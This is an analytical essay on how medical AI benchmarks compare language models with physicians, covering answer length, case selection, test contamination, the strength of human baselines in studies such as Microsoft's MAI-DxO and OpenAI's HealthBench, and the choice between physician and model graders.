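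Brevity matters clinically when the reader has to act quickly or has little attention to spare. A nurse reading Answer Y would find six reasonable points and might not notice that none of them is to send the patient to a hospital. Long answers can also cause harm if they suggest tests the patient doesn't need, because a false alarm can lead to more tests and unnecessary treatment. Length can matter outside emergencies too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tends to give longer and more detailed replies than is desirable in some conversations about harm reduction, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous.

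A length correction is more likely to hide useful content when the answer has to stand alone. A patient going home with a new drug needs to know how to take it, which side effects are dangerous and when to come back, and a short reply that doesn't say when to come back is worse than a longer one that does. The same is true of a consultation for a physician who can't easily ask a follow-up question. The omissions in NOHARM were often of this kind, so a heavy length penalty on such cases would reward answers that Wu and colleagues consider unsafe.

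Researchers can avoid much of this problem by controlling length before they score, as Sengupta and Panda did when they evened out the length of the skin treatment plans. A shared word limit goes further because it also tests the choice of what to leave out. Anyone who uses words on the driving warning has fewer left for the emergency referral. But the limit has to suit the case. Two hundred words are plenty for the sudden headache but probably too few for a woman pregnant with twins who has asthma and dangerously high blood pressure.

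## Which cases are chosen

A sudden headache is a poor test of diagnosis, because nearly every physician and every leading model would suggest a brain bleed. If every case were like this, both would score close to 100%. On rare diseases, a model trained on far more case reports than any doctor has read could lead by a wide margin. Researchers therefore influence the result when they choose the cases.

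### Four kinds of case

| Kind of case | How rare the conditions are | How tidy it is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzle | Much rarer than in practice | Very tidy | Common illnesses, healthy patients, most irrelevant details |
| Written vignette | Whatever mix the writers choose | Tidy, often a paragraph or two | Anything the writers didn't think of |
| Simulated conversation | Whatever mix the designers choose | Untidy by design | A real patient to examine and follow up |
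| Real record | Close to one hospital's practice | Untidy | Whatever the staff never wrote down |

A vignette is a short description of an invented or simplified patient. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 of them for *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Some patients needed immediate care, some were borderline, and some came with misleading clues. A model's average score depends partly on how many of each kind the researchers wrote, and that mix may not match the patients at any hospital.

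In a simulated conversation, the answerer has to ask for information that a vignette would give all at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published puzzles into such conversations. The answerer starts with two or three sentences, and a separate language model with the whole article reveals each finding only on request. In early trials, physicians and models often asked for tests that the article didn't mention. The separate model at first replied that the result was not available, which revealed that the line of inquiry would not lead to the diagnosis, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case.

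The choice of tests in an ordinary published case puzzle gives a clue to anyone who reads the whole case, because somebody thought each test was worth including.

Cases taken from real conversations can be harder for models to judge. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, models judged how urgently patients needed care from conversations between patients and staff in a Korean emergency department. They often rated minor problems as urgent when words such as "bleeding" or "pain" came up. They underestimated the urgency of some patients when the conversation left out something important, such as why another clinic had sent the patient.

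Records can also supply far more cases than anyone could write. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best of seven models from 2025 gave the same urgency level as the hospital's physicians 61.7% of the time (weighted kappa about 0.47). One of 25 physicians had chosen the reference level for each visit at the time, so disagreements reflect both the model's errors and the physicians' inconsistency.

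### Why the *New England Journal* became the test

Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, introduced the journal's case conferences in 1923. In each one, an expert reasons in front of colleagues using only the patient's history and early test results. McDuff and colleagues describe the articles as lightly edited transcriptions that usually end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

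In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* that researchers judge medical computing systems on difficult cases, and developers of diagnostic programs have used the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences ever since. These cases are hard, their diagnoses are backed by good evidence, and the journal keeps publishing new ones. Because the series has run for a century, researchers can also roughly compare a new model with programs from decades ago.

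The journal publishes these cases for teaching. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "highly curated and information dense" and notes that they are biased toward rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

This bias penalizes doctors for suspecting common illnesses first, a habit that serves them well in practice. Suppose a certain kind of cough comes from an ordinary infection in 99 patients out of 100 and from a rare disease in the other one. A doctor who always suspects the infection first is right 99% of the time in a clinic, but scores 0% if the journal prints only the rare case. A model can learn from old cases to suspect the rare disease first, as GPT-5 seems to have done when it named a rare brain disease after a few words.

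Nori and colleagues report that generalist physicians solved 19.9% of the puzzles they attempted, whereas Microsoft's diagnostic system, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 85.5% at its most thorough setting. *Science* published a newer version of the work in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), the system scored about 83% in that version and doctors who could look things up scored about 36%. The puzzles include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that suspected something exotic in every patient would not be penalized for it here, but it would cause a lot of needless testing in a family practice.

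### The 2026 *Science* study

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, using puzzles, vignettes and real records. Their results show how the gap between the model and clinicians changes with the kind of case, though o1 is now far behind the best models.

| Cases | o1 series | Clinicians |
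|---|---|---|
| 143 *New England Journal* conferences | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Less accurate on the 101 cases available for comparison |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | 78 of 80 notes perfect | 28 of 80 for attending physicians |
| 5 management cases | Median 89% | Median 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median 97% | Median 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| 5 cases that ask for probabilities | Similar to GPT-4 | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more |
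| 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67.1% exact or very close | 55.3% and 50.0% |

Only the emergency experiment tested physicians for this study. The other five reused clinicians' scores from earlier work, including studies by McDuff and colleagues and by Goh and colleagues.

The model led by 55 points on the management cases, which came from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomized trial with 92 physicians. According to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, one question in this set divides 19 points among 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. Asking whether the patient can afford food earns as much as ordering a CT scan of the abdomen. This scoring favors long answers, so some of the model's lead probably comes from the checklist.

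The model's lists of must-not-miss diagnoses were not significantly better than the physicians'. On the six unpublished vignettes, it scored an estimated 20 points higher than physicians without AI, but the uncertainty ranged from slightly below zero to 41 points (p = 0.055), and it scored about the same as GPT-4. These were the only unpublished vignettes, but six are too few to conclude that this is why the lead was uncertain, and 20 points is still the best estimate.

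The emergency experiment is the strongest of the six. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients from those who came to a Boston teaching hospital's emergency department over two weeks and were admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76. Two physicians read each patient's full record, including later visits, to establish the final diagnosis. The model and two attending internists then received the text available at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

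| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 was right for nine more patients than Physician 1 at triage and two more on admission. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage. But the gap between o1 and the average of the two physicians was about the same at the first two stages (14 and 15 points) and about half as large on admission (7 points).

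The records included the treating staff's presumptive diagnosis at triage and their full assessment and plan by admission. Anyone who copied the admitting doctor's leading diagnosis would probably have done well at the last stage, which leaves little room for a gap between the model and the clinicians. A wider gap at earlier stages therefore may not mean that the model's advantage lies in working from little information.

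The model worked from real records, but these were the emergency team's notes. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, stresses in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the team had already interviewed and examined the patients and decided which tests to order. The sample also left out everyone the department sent home. A list of alarming possibilities does the most harm to those patients, so the experiment could not show how often the model would have worried them needlessly.

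Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the study came from a single elite hospital and did not analyze which patients the model got wrong. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," but that it would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*).

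The physicians and the AI also worked only from text, so the physicians couldn't see how sick a patient looked or hear a hesitation, as they could in person. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that cases tidied up by clinicians "may therefore overstate the performance of AI models" on everyday data.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, the early version of the paper, reported superhuman performance in every experiment. The published version drops the word "superhuman" and adds the missing gains to its limitations. The results hardly changed (the triage figure for o1 was 65.8% in the early version), so the new wording reflects a more careful reading of much the same data. The published abstract still states that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that wasn't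 statistically significant.

### Choosing cases by who fails them

Researchers often drop easy cases so that scores don't cluster near the maximum, but how they decide which cases are easy can reverse the result. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 cases and doctors solve 60, and the model's success on a case is unrelated to the doctors'. To make the test harder, the researchers keep the 30 cases the model failed and only 10 that it solved. The model now scores 25% on the remaining 40 cases, while the doctors still score about 60%.

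| Cases kept | Number of cases | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 100 | 70% | 60% |
| The model's 30 failures and 10 of its successes | 40 | 10/40 = 25% | 24/40 = 60% |
| The doctors' 40 failures and 10 of their successes | 50 | 35/50 = 70% | 10/50 = 20% |

Keeping only the cases the model failed turns its 10-point lead over the doctors into a 35-point deficit, while keeping only the cases the doctors failed raises the lead to 50 points. Each filter makes the side whose mistakes determine the selection look worse, although neither side's ability has changed.

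In practice, the model and the doctors fail on some of the same cases, because some cases are hard for everybody. If the doctors solved only 12 of the model's 30 failures and 48 of its 70 successes, they would still solve 60 of the 100 cases. On the 40 filtered cases they would score about 47%, so their lead over the model would shrink from 35 points to 22.

Luck also exaggerates the effect, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a third of its 30 failures were on cases it solves half the time, running it again on the same 40 cases would raise its score from 25% to about 36%. Researchers who use one run to choose cases should therefore score the model on a new run.

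HealthBench Hard shows how much such a filter can change scores. It consists of 1,000 HealthBench conversations that most models still failed when OpenAI released it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o falls from 32.0 on the full benchmark to 0.0 on the hard set, o1 from 41.8 to 7.9, and o3 from 59.8 to 31.6. All seven models compared lost between 28 and 34 points and kept their order. A hypothetical physician who scored 25 on both sets would come last on the full benchmark and third on the hard set. Actual physicians would presumably lose points on the hard set too, but there's no reason to expect them to lose as many.

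The filter can change how the models rank. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered general language tests with 18 models in turn, and the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept an unusually large share of the questions on which human annotators disagreed. In medicine, that would mean more cases like the kidney patients on dialysis, where the apparent error may be a defensible choice.

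Bowman and Dahl also note in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that filtering can remove every example of a skill that the filtering model already has. For example, if the model always recognizes a brain bleed from a sudden headache, filtering removes those cases, and the test no longer provides evidence that the model handles them safely.

Several medical benchmarks select for difficulty, including the five hard cases of Ismail and colleagues. OpenAI enriched HealthBench Professional about 3.5-fold with examples that were difficult for its recent models, according to the abstract on Wizwand, so low model scores on it result partly from this selection.

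The journal's puzzles are biased the other way, because an editor chooses them to challenge physicians. They are a mild version of the third row in the table. The bias is stronger in cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program that takes patients whose doctors could not find a diagnosis despite extensive testing. Solving such a case is impressive and could be very useful to the patient, but comparing the model's success rate on these cases with that of ordinary clinicians would be unfair. A fairer set includes every case that meets a rule fixed in advance, as Brodeur and colleagues did when they sampled two weeks of admissions.

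### Cases the model has already seen

If a model's training data included a case and its answer, the model may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out, a problem researchers call leakage or contamination. The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that developers may still have trained models on some of them. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can only look for indirect signs of leakage.

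The usual check for contamination, meaning that test cases appeared in the training data, compares a model's results on cases published before and after that data ended. For o1-preview, the cutoff was October 2023. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59). Those percentages imply 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. With so few later cases, the true drop could be zero or more than 20 points. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that contamination was unlikely, but that only a prospective study, with patients who fall ill after the model is finished, could rule it out.

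Testing only on new cases is a better safeguard. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent puzzles, most of them too new to be in the models' training data, and did not run their system on them until its design was final. It did about as well on these as on the older 248. Holding cases back also guards against developers adjusting a system to suit the particular cases they keep testing it on. But a set of new cases has to be replaced as newer models are trained. The conferences published after o1-preview's training probably predate the training of a model released in late 2026.

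Private cases stay useful as tests for longer. The six diagnostic cases in the *Science* study come from a 1994 evaluation of computer programs, and researchers have kept them unpublished for three decades to prevent memorization. Hospital records, like those of the emergency patients or NOHARM's consultations, are already private. But outsiders can't check whether private cases are fair or their answers right. Some tests are also only partly private. Buckley, Conci and colleagues withhold their main set of questions, but the questions are based on conferences and images that the journal had already published.

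The third remedy is to alter known cases. Buckley, Conci and colleagues removed the normal findings, such as a scan that showed nothing wrong, and the models' first-choice accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. This could mean that the models reason well from the remaining findings or that they remember the cases. A better test would change one decisive finding so that the correct diagnosis changes. A model relying on memory would tend to give the old answer.

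Even in private cases, the material given to an AI can include the diagnosis. Buckley, Conci and colleagues gave their AI system, CaBot, the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, and it named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them (64%). Among 26 patients whose letters didn't mention the diagnosis, it named the diagnosis or gene for eight (31%).

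## Which clinicians are compared, and under what conditions

The human score depends heavily on who the clinicians are and what resources they may use. Doctors who could look things up scored about 36% on Microsoft's version of the *New England Journal* puzzles. Those who couldn't scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### Choices that move the human score

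Researchers can recruit generalists or specialists, but specialists are a stronger baseline only if the cases fall in their own field. Suppose a test covers ten specialties equally, a model scores 70% in each, and every specialist scores 85% in their own field and 40% elsewhere. Specialists who see only cases from their own field beat the model by 15 points. If the researchers assign cases at random, the same specialists average 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 40 = 44.5% and lose by 25.5 points.

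The baseline can also be the average clinician or the best one, but the best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose 21 equally good physicians each try 36 cases and have a 20% chance of solving each one. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 36) = 6.7 percentage points. The highest of the 21 scores would usually be about 33%, almost two standard deviations above 20%. Researchers comparing a model with the best clinician should therefore identify that clinician on one set of cases and score them on another. Luck also raises the score of the best of many models or settings.

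Time limits and bans on reference books mostly disadvantage clinicians, because a model answers in seconds and its training has already exposed it to much of what a physician would look up in a textbook. If the time limit is lifted, whether physicians use the extra time depends partly on how the researchers pay them. A flat fee per case encourages them to work quickly, while a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to check their answers.

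Clinicians also write differently depending on what they think the grader wants. The physician who wrote Answer X to the sudden headache had good reason to stop after the emergency referral and the scan, but leaving out four smaller items lost 11 points. If the instructions had asked for a complete plan, including what to tell the patient, the physician could have added all four in a few sentences and raised the score from 69% to 100% (35/35) without knowing any more medicine. Wu and colleagues dealt with this in NOHARM by giving their physicians and models closely matching requests for completeness.

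Clinicians' effort is harder to control. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* recruited 30 gastroenterologists for 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms, but excluded eight who answered fewer than 40% of the questions. The remaining 22 were a strong baseline on paper, with a median of 18.5 years of experience in the field, but they answered 1,283 of their 1,474 questions (87%), while the seven models answered all of them.

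There is more than one reasonable way to count the missing answers. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the gastroenterologists were right on half of the questions they answered:

| How the researchers treat missing answers | Physicians' score |
|---|---|
| Drop the eight and ignore the others' missing answers | 50% |
| Drop the eight and count the others' missing answers as wrong | 44% |
| Keep all 30 and count every missing answer as wrong | 35% |

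A model that scored 45% would score below the physicians by the first method and above them by the other two. Ignoring missing answers inflates the scores of physicians who skipped the hard cases, while counting those answers as wrong understates the ability of physicians who were just too busy to respond.

The gastroenterologists also named only 1.4 possible diagnoses per question on average, compared with 4.4 to 5.6 for the models. They may have been confident in one answer or found it tedious to type more. Either way, a score that gives credit for the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list would favor the models. In the earlier example of an answerer whose first guess is right 30% of the time, 1.4 guesses would include the diagnosis in about 36% of cases and five guesses in 65%.

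An unfamiliar format can also lower a score. Few doctors, for example, write out findings for and against each diagnosis for real patients, as Goh and colleagues' 19-point checklist required. Language can add to the difficulty. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes EDBench-CP, a benchmark of real emergency visits for chest pain in which the answerer has to request each piece of evidence at a cost. Each physician who tried it worked on different patients, reading machine-translated cases and writing diagnoses in Chinese. A low score might therefore reflect a poor translation or harder patients. The researchers treat these scores only as a reference point and plan a larger study, in which physicians from several hospitals will work in their own language, with their own style of notes, on the same patients as the models.

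Recruiting new clinicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers reuse human scores from earlier work, as Brodeur and colleagues did in five of their six experiments. This is reasonable if the model gets the same cases, instructions and grading standard, though each is hard to reproduce years later. Human scores also go out of date because guidelines change and clinicians get new tools.

Four of the main studies made these choices quite differently:

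| Study | Clinicians | Tools | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 50 physicians, nearly half of them residents | Usual references; half also had GPT-4 | One hour for up to six cases |
| Nori and colleagues, 2025 | 21 generalists | None | No limit |
| HealthBench Professional, 2026 | Physicians matched to the specialty of the case | The web | No limit |
| OpenAI's comparison of June 2026 | Physicians | The internet, but no AI | No limit |

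### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

Nori and colleagues tested physicians and AI systems in the same simulated conversations. A language model supplied findings on request, and the physician or AI system then gave a single final diagnosis, so neither could gain from offering a long list. A judge, also a language model, scored the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

The 21 physicians practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They completed 36 cases each on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses.

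Microsoft's own entry was MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests to distinguish them. A third argues against the current favorite, a fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 working alone treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons in the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

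Nori and colleagues estimated costs from one large American health system's prices, plus $300 for each visit to a physician.

| Answerer | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels, with another to choose among their answers | 85.5% | $7,184 |

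The AI scores in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 newest. This mismatch probably didn't inflate the AI's lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. The best physician scored 41%. If all 21 physicians were equally skilled, the top score would typically be about 33% by luck, so some probably were better than others at this task. GPT-4o, then more than a year old, still beat the best physician while spending less on tests.

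Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to hurry. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. Diagnoses tended to be more accurate when physicians spent more on tests, so some of them may have stopped too early. Microsoft's developers could refine their system on the older cases first.

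### The objection to the baseline

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* claimed that Microsoft's system was four times better than experienced doctors. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, consult colleagues, or refer patients to specialists. A family doctor who met one of these patients would normally refer them to a specialist within a visit or two. The study therefore tested generalists on a task they usually pass on to someone else, without the help they would have used in the meantime.

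Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the journal's cases cover all of medicine, and they consider it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master them all. They banned search engines because the original articles are online. One puzzle opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%, details specific enough that a search might find the article. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have let a model help the physicians. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves, and they call the resulting score a first-order approximation.

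The risk of leaked answers is a good reason to restrict searching, but it doesn't apply to a printed textbook or a colleague who hasn't read the article. Measuring unaided ability is a more debatable reason. A model retains what it learned from textbooks in training, so a closed-book rule takes away something that only the physicians need. But a physician who needs a book to think of a rare disease may never open the right one, so a model that names the disease without help has a real advantage.

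Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They can't answer this from their results because they tested no specialists or teams.

### The version in *Science*

The peer-reviewed version of October 2026 had a stronger human baseline because physicians could use textbooks and online references. It also added a second set of more typical emergency department cases. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both newer than the o3 model used for the 2025 results.

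| Comparison | Microsoft's system | Physicians | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, puzzles, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 points | 4.3 |
| 2026, puzzles, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 points | 3.8 |
| 2026, puzzles, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 1.7 |

News reports on Microsoft's MAI-DxO used different physician baselines. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) leads with "more than twice as accurate as general physicians," which compares the tool with physicians who had references. The subheading of *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean report, gives 3.7 times, which compares it with physicians who didn't. Both figures are correct, but doctors rarely have to work without references.

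The system probably didn't get worse, even though its score fell from 85.5% to 83%. The earlier score came from several panels working together, while the new one seems to come from a single panel without a budget, which scored 81.9% in 2025. The score for physicians without references rose only slightly, from 19.9% to 22%, but physicians with references scored 36%, 14 points higher. If any of them found the journal's own article, that 36% would be too high and the system's true lead would be larger.

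The comparison is still between a simulated panel and one physician at a time. Suppose three generalists worked on each case together, each had an independent 36% chance of solving it, and the group always recognized a correct answer when someone proposed it. The team would solve 1 − 0.64³ = 74% of the cases. This is an upper limit, because physicians tend to fail on the same hard cases and teams sometimes reject a correct idea. Up to 38 points of a 47-point gap could therefore come from comparing a group with an individual.

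However, the simulated panel is not the main source of the AI's lead. Сизов reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the puzzles, only about four points below Microsoft's system. The panel helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its puzzle score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. One model working alone was therefore far ahead of one generalist with a textbook. It is still unclear whether it would beat the specialists who usually see such patients.

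Microsoft plans to run a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to the system while receiving ordinary care, including triage, specialist consultations and tests, and the researchers will compare its advice with that of the physicians. The physicians will have their usual tools and colleagues and will be able to see the patients.

### Physicians who can use the model

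Most of these baselines exclude AI, though physicians increasingly have access to it. A 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues was an early test of physicians working with AI. Its 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, from internal, family and emergency medicine, had an hour to complete up to six cases. All could use their ordinary references, and one group could also use GPT-4.

Physicians' median score on the 19-point checklist was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%. They estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it, and physicians with access to it also did much worse than the model alone. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models do better both alone and as assistants, but the study's design raises questions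 that also apply to later studies.

The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the physicians who used it got no training and wrote their own prompts under time pressure. Some probably used it like a search engine, asking about one symptom at a time. The trial tested GPT-4 as an aid for physicians with little preparation, and training might have produced a different result.

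The checklist may also have contributed to the model's 16-percentage-point lead. That lead equals about three of the 19 points on the checklist, and a physician could lose four by leaving out the findings that count against two of the three diagnoses. A model fills in the form completely every time, but a busy physician in a clinic might see no reason to write down evidence against a diagnosis already ruled out.

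In its 2025 work on HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to write the best replies they could to some of the benchmark's conversations. One group could use the internet but not AI. Other physicians were given replies that OpenAI's models had written to the same conversation, which they could edit or combine. Physicians who started from the replies of autumn 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from the replies of April 2025 models did not, on average. The physicians who worked without AI scored lowest.

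The experiment supports only the conclusion that physicians' edits stopped earning points on HealthBench's checklists, though it is sometimes read as proof that physicians no longer have anything to add. A physician who deletes three paragraphs of padding or tones down an alarming sentence may make the reply more useful but lose points. Some physicians may also have accepted a fluent draft with few changes, since a good draft leaves less to object to. To find out whether the edits improved the replies, OpenAI would have needed other physicians to compare the versions before and after editing without knowing which was which.

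The format probably lowered the scores of the physicians who wrote alone. Few doctors write long replies to strangers' health questions as part of their job, so a low score can reflect short answers as well as poor advice. The physicians with drafts started with a page of text in the expected format.

### Specialists with unlimited time

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has one of the strongest physician baselines so far. It covers work that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians matched to the specialty of each conversation wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and access to the web. These conditions address most of the complaints about Microsoft's 2025 baseline.

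| Answerer | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4, the model without the product's additions | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians scored within 0.1 points of Google's model, 4.4 points below GPT-5.4 and 7.6 points above xAI's model. These scores could therefore support a claim that AI beats, equals or trails doctors, depending on the model. The product led the physicians by 15 points, much more than the base model did. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 64.7 would put it 21 points above the physicians.

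OpenAI enriched the test with conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should lower their scores more than those of the physicians or of other companies' models. On conversations not selected this way, GPT-5.4 would probably lead the physicians by more than 4.4 points.

But OpenAI also built the benchmark, organized the writing of its checklists and sells ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that came first. Its developers presumably had a clear idea of what OpenAI considers a good reply, even if they never saw the test questions, while the physicians in the baseline had to guess. Neither effect is easy to measure from outside, so the 15-point lead is best understood as the result of a test that OpenAI designed, with harder cases than usual for OpenAI.

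Answer length also complicates the comparison. Under OpenAI's length adjustment for this benchmark, a physician's reply as short as the clinicians' answers in WHBench would gain about 4.2 points. That is almost the whole gap between the physicians and GPT-5.4, so adding the adjustment to the physicians' score could nearly close the gap, and removing it could nearly double it.

The physicians' score is also surprisingly low. Specialists with unlimited time and web access earned fewer than half of the points on checklists that physicians wrote. The criteria probably include many things that a competent specialist wouldn't write down for a colleague. If so, some of the models' lead comes from predicting what the checklist contains. The physicians also may not have tried very hard, since having no time limit doesn't help much when patients are waiting. Researchers could distinguish these explanations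 by showing the physicians the criteria they missed and asking whether they had forgotten each one, disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to mention.

In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians. Such ratings have one advantage over checklist scores, which is that physician raters can notice a useful remark the checklist omits. But raters can also prefer a reply for its polish or thoroughness, which a model produces easily. The comparison provides little evidence about physicians' usual work, in which they would ask the patient a question and wait for the answer before giving advice.

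### Ordinary conditions or the best ones

Researchers have to decide whether the baseline should represent clinicians as they normally work or at their best. The argument for ordinary conditions is that they determine the care patients actually get. Someone with a worrying rash on a Sunday night is choosing between a chatbot and whichever doctor they can reach, if any. A hospital considering an AI tool wants to know whether it would improve on the current staff with their current workload. Knowing that a specialist with plenty of time could do better doesn't help either of them much.

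Ordinary working conditions are hard to reproduce, and studies tend to include only the constraints. A physician in a study often has ten minutes and no colleagues, while one in a clinic may also have ten minutes but can look at the patient, call a specialist, or ask the patient to return tomorrow to see how the illness develops. Removing those options lowers the human score below what it would be in practice, even if the time limit is realistic. A baseline without AI is also becoming less typical as more doctors use AI. Wu and colleagues came closer to normal practice by letting physicians use any tool they liked in one part of their study.

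The case for testing clinicians under their best conditions is strongest when the claim compares AI with medicine as a whole. According to Сизов, Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and in coordinating care. Beating individual generalists, with or without textbooks, can't show that an AI has this ability. The right comparison would be with specialists who have their colleagues, records and tests, and enough time to use them.

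A strong baseline also helps to explain a gap. If physicians catch up when given references, the model's advantage came partly from access to facts, and if they catch up when told what earns points on the checklist, it came partly from format. A gap that remains after both is more likely to reflect better judgment. Comparing Microsoft's two groups of physicians shows that references account for about 14 of the 61 points, which the 2025 study could not have shown.

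Few patients receive care under the best conditions. A model that scores below a team of specialists may still give better advice than most people can get, and a study that used only the specialist baseline would not show this. If the budget allows, testing both specialists and typical clinicians on the same cases is therefore much more informative than testing twice as many of one group.

Comparing models with specialists who can use references need not take much more clinician time. The generalists in Microsoft's 2025 study spent about 150 hours on 764 diagnoses, at 11.8 minutes each. Three specialists per case, each working for an hour with any references they liked, could have covered the same 56 cases in 168 hours.

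## Who does the grading

After clinicians and models answer the same cases, physicians grade the answers in some studies and a language model grades them in others. The choice of grader can reverse a result, as it did with the skin treatment plans.

### How physicians and model judges work

Physicians usually grade blind, without being told who wrote an answer. They read the case, the answer and the checklist, and mark each criterion. In most of their experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians score each answer separately. When the scores differed, the two discussed them or a third physician decided.

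A model judge gets the same material as text. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 receives a case, an answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short reason. Grading one model on the whole benchmark takes 75,000 of these decisions, too many for physicians to repeat whenever a new model comes out.

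Model judges also cost much less than clinicians. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five models and six clinicians graded answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The clinicians cost $9.17 per answer, and the most expensive model cost about 12 cents.

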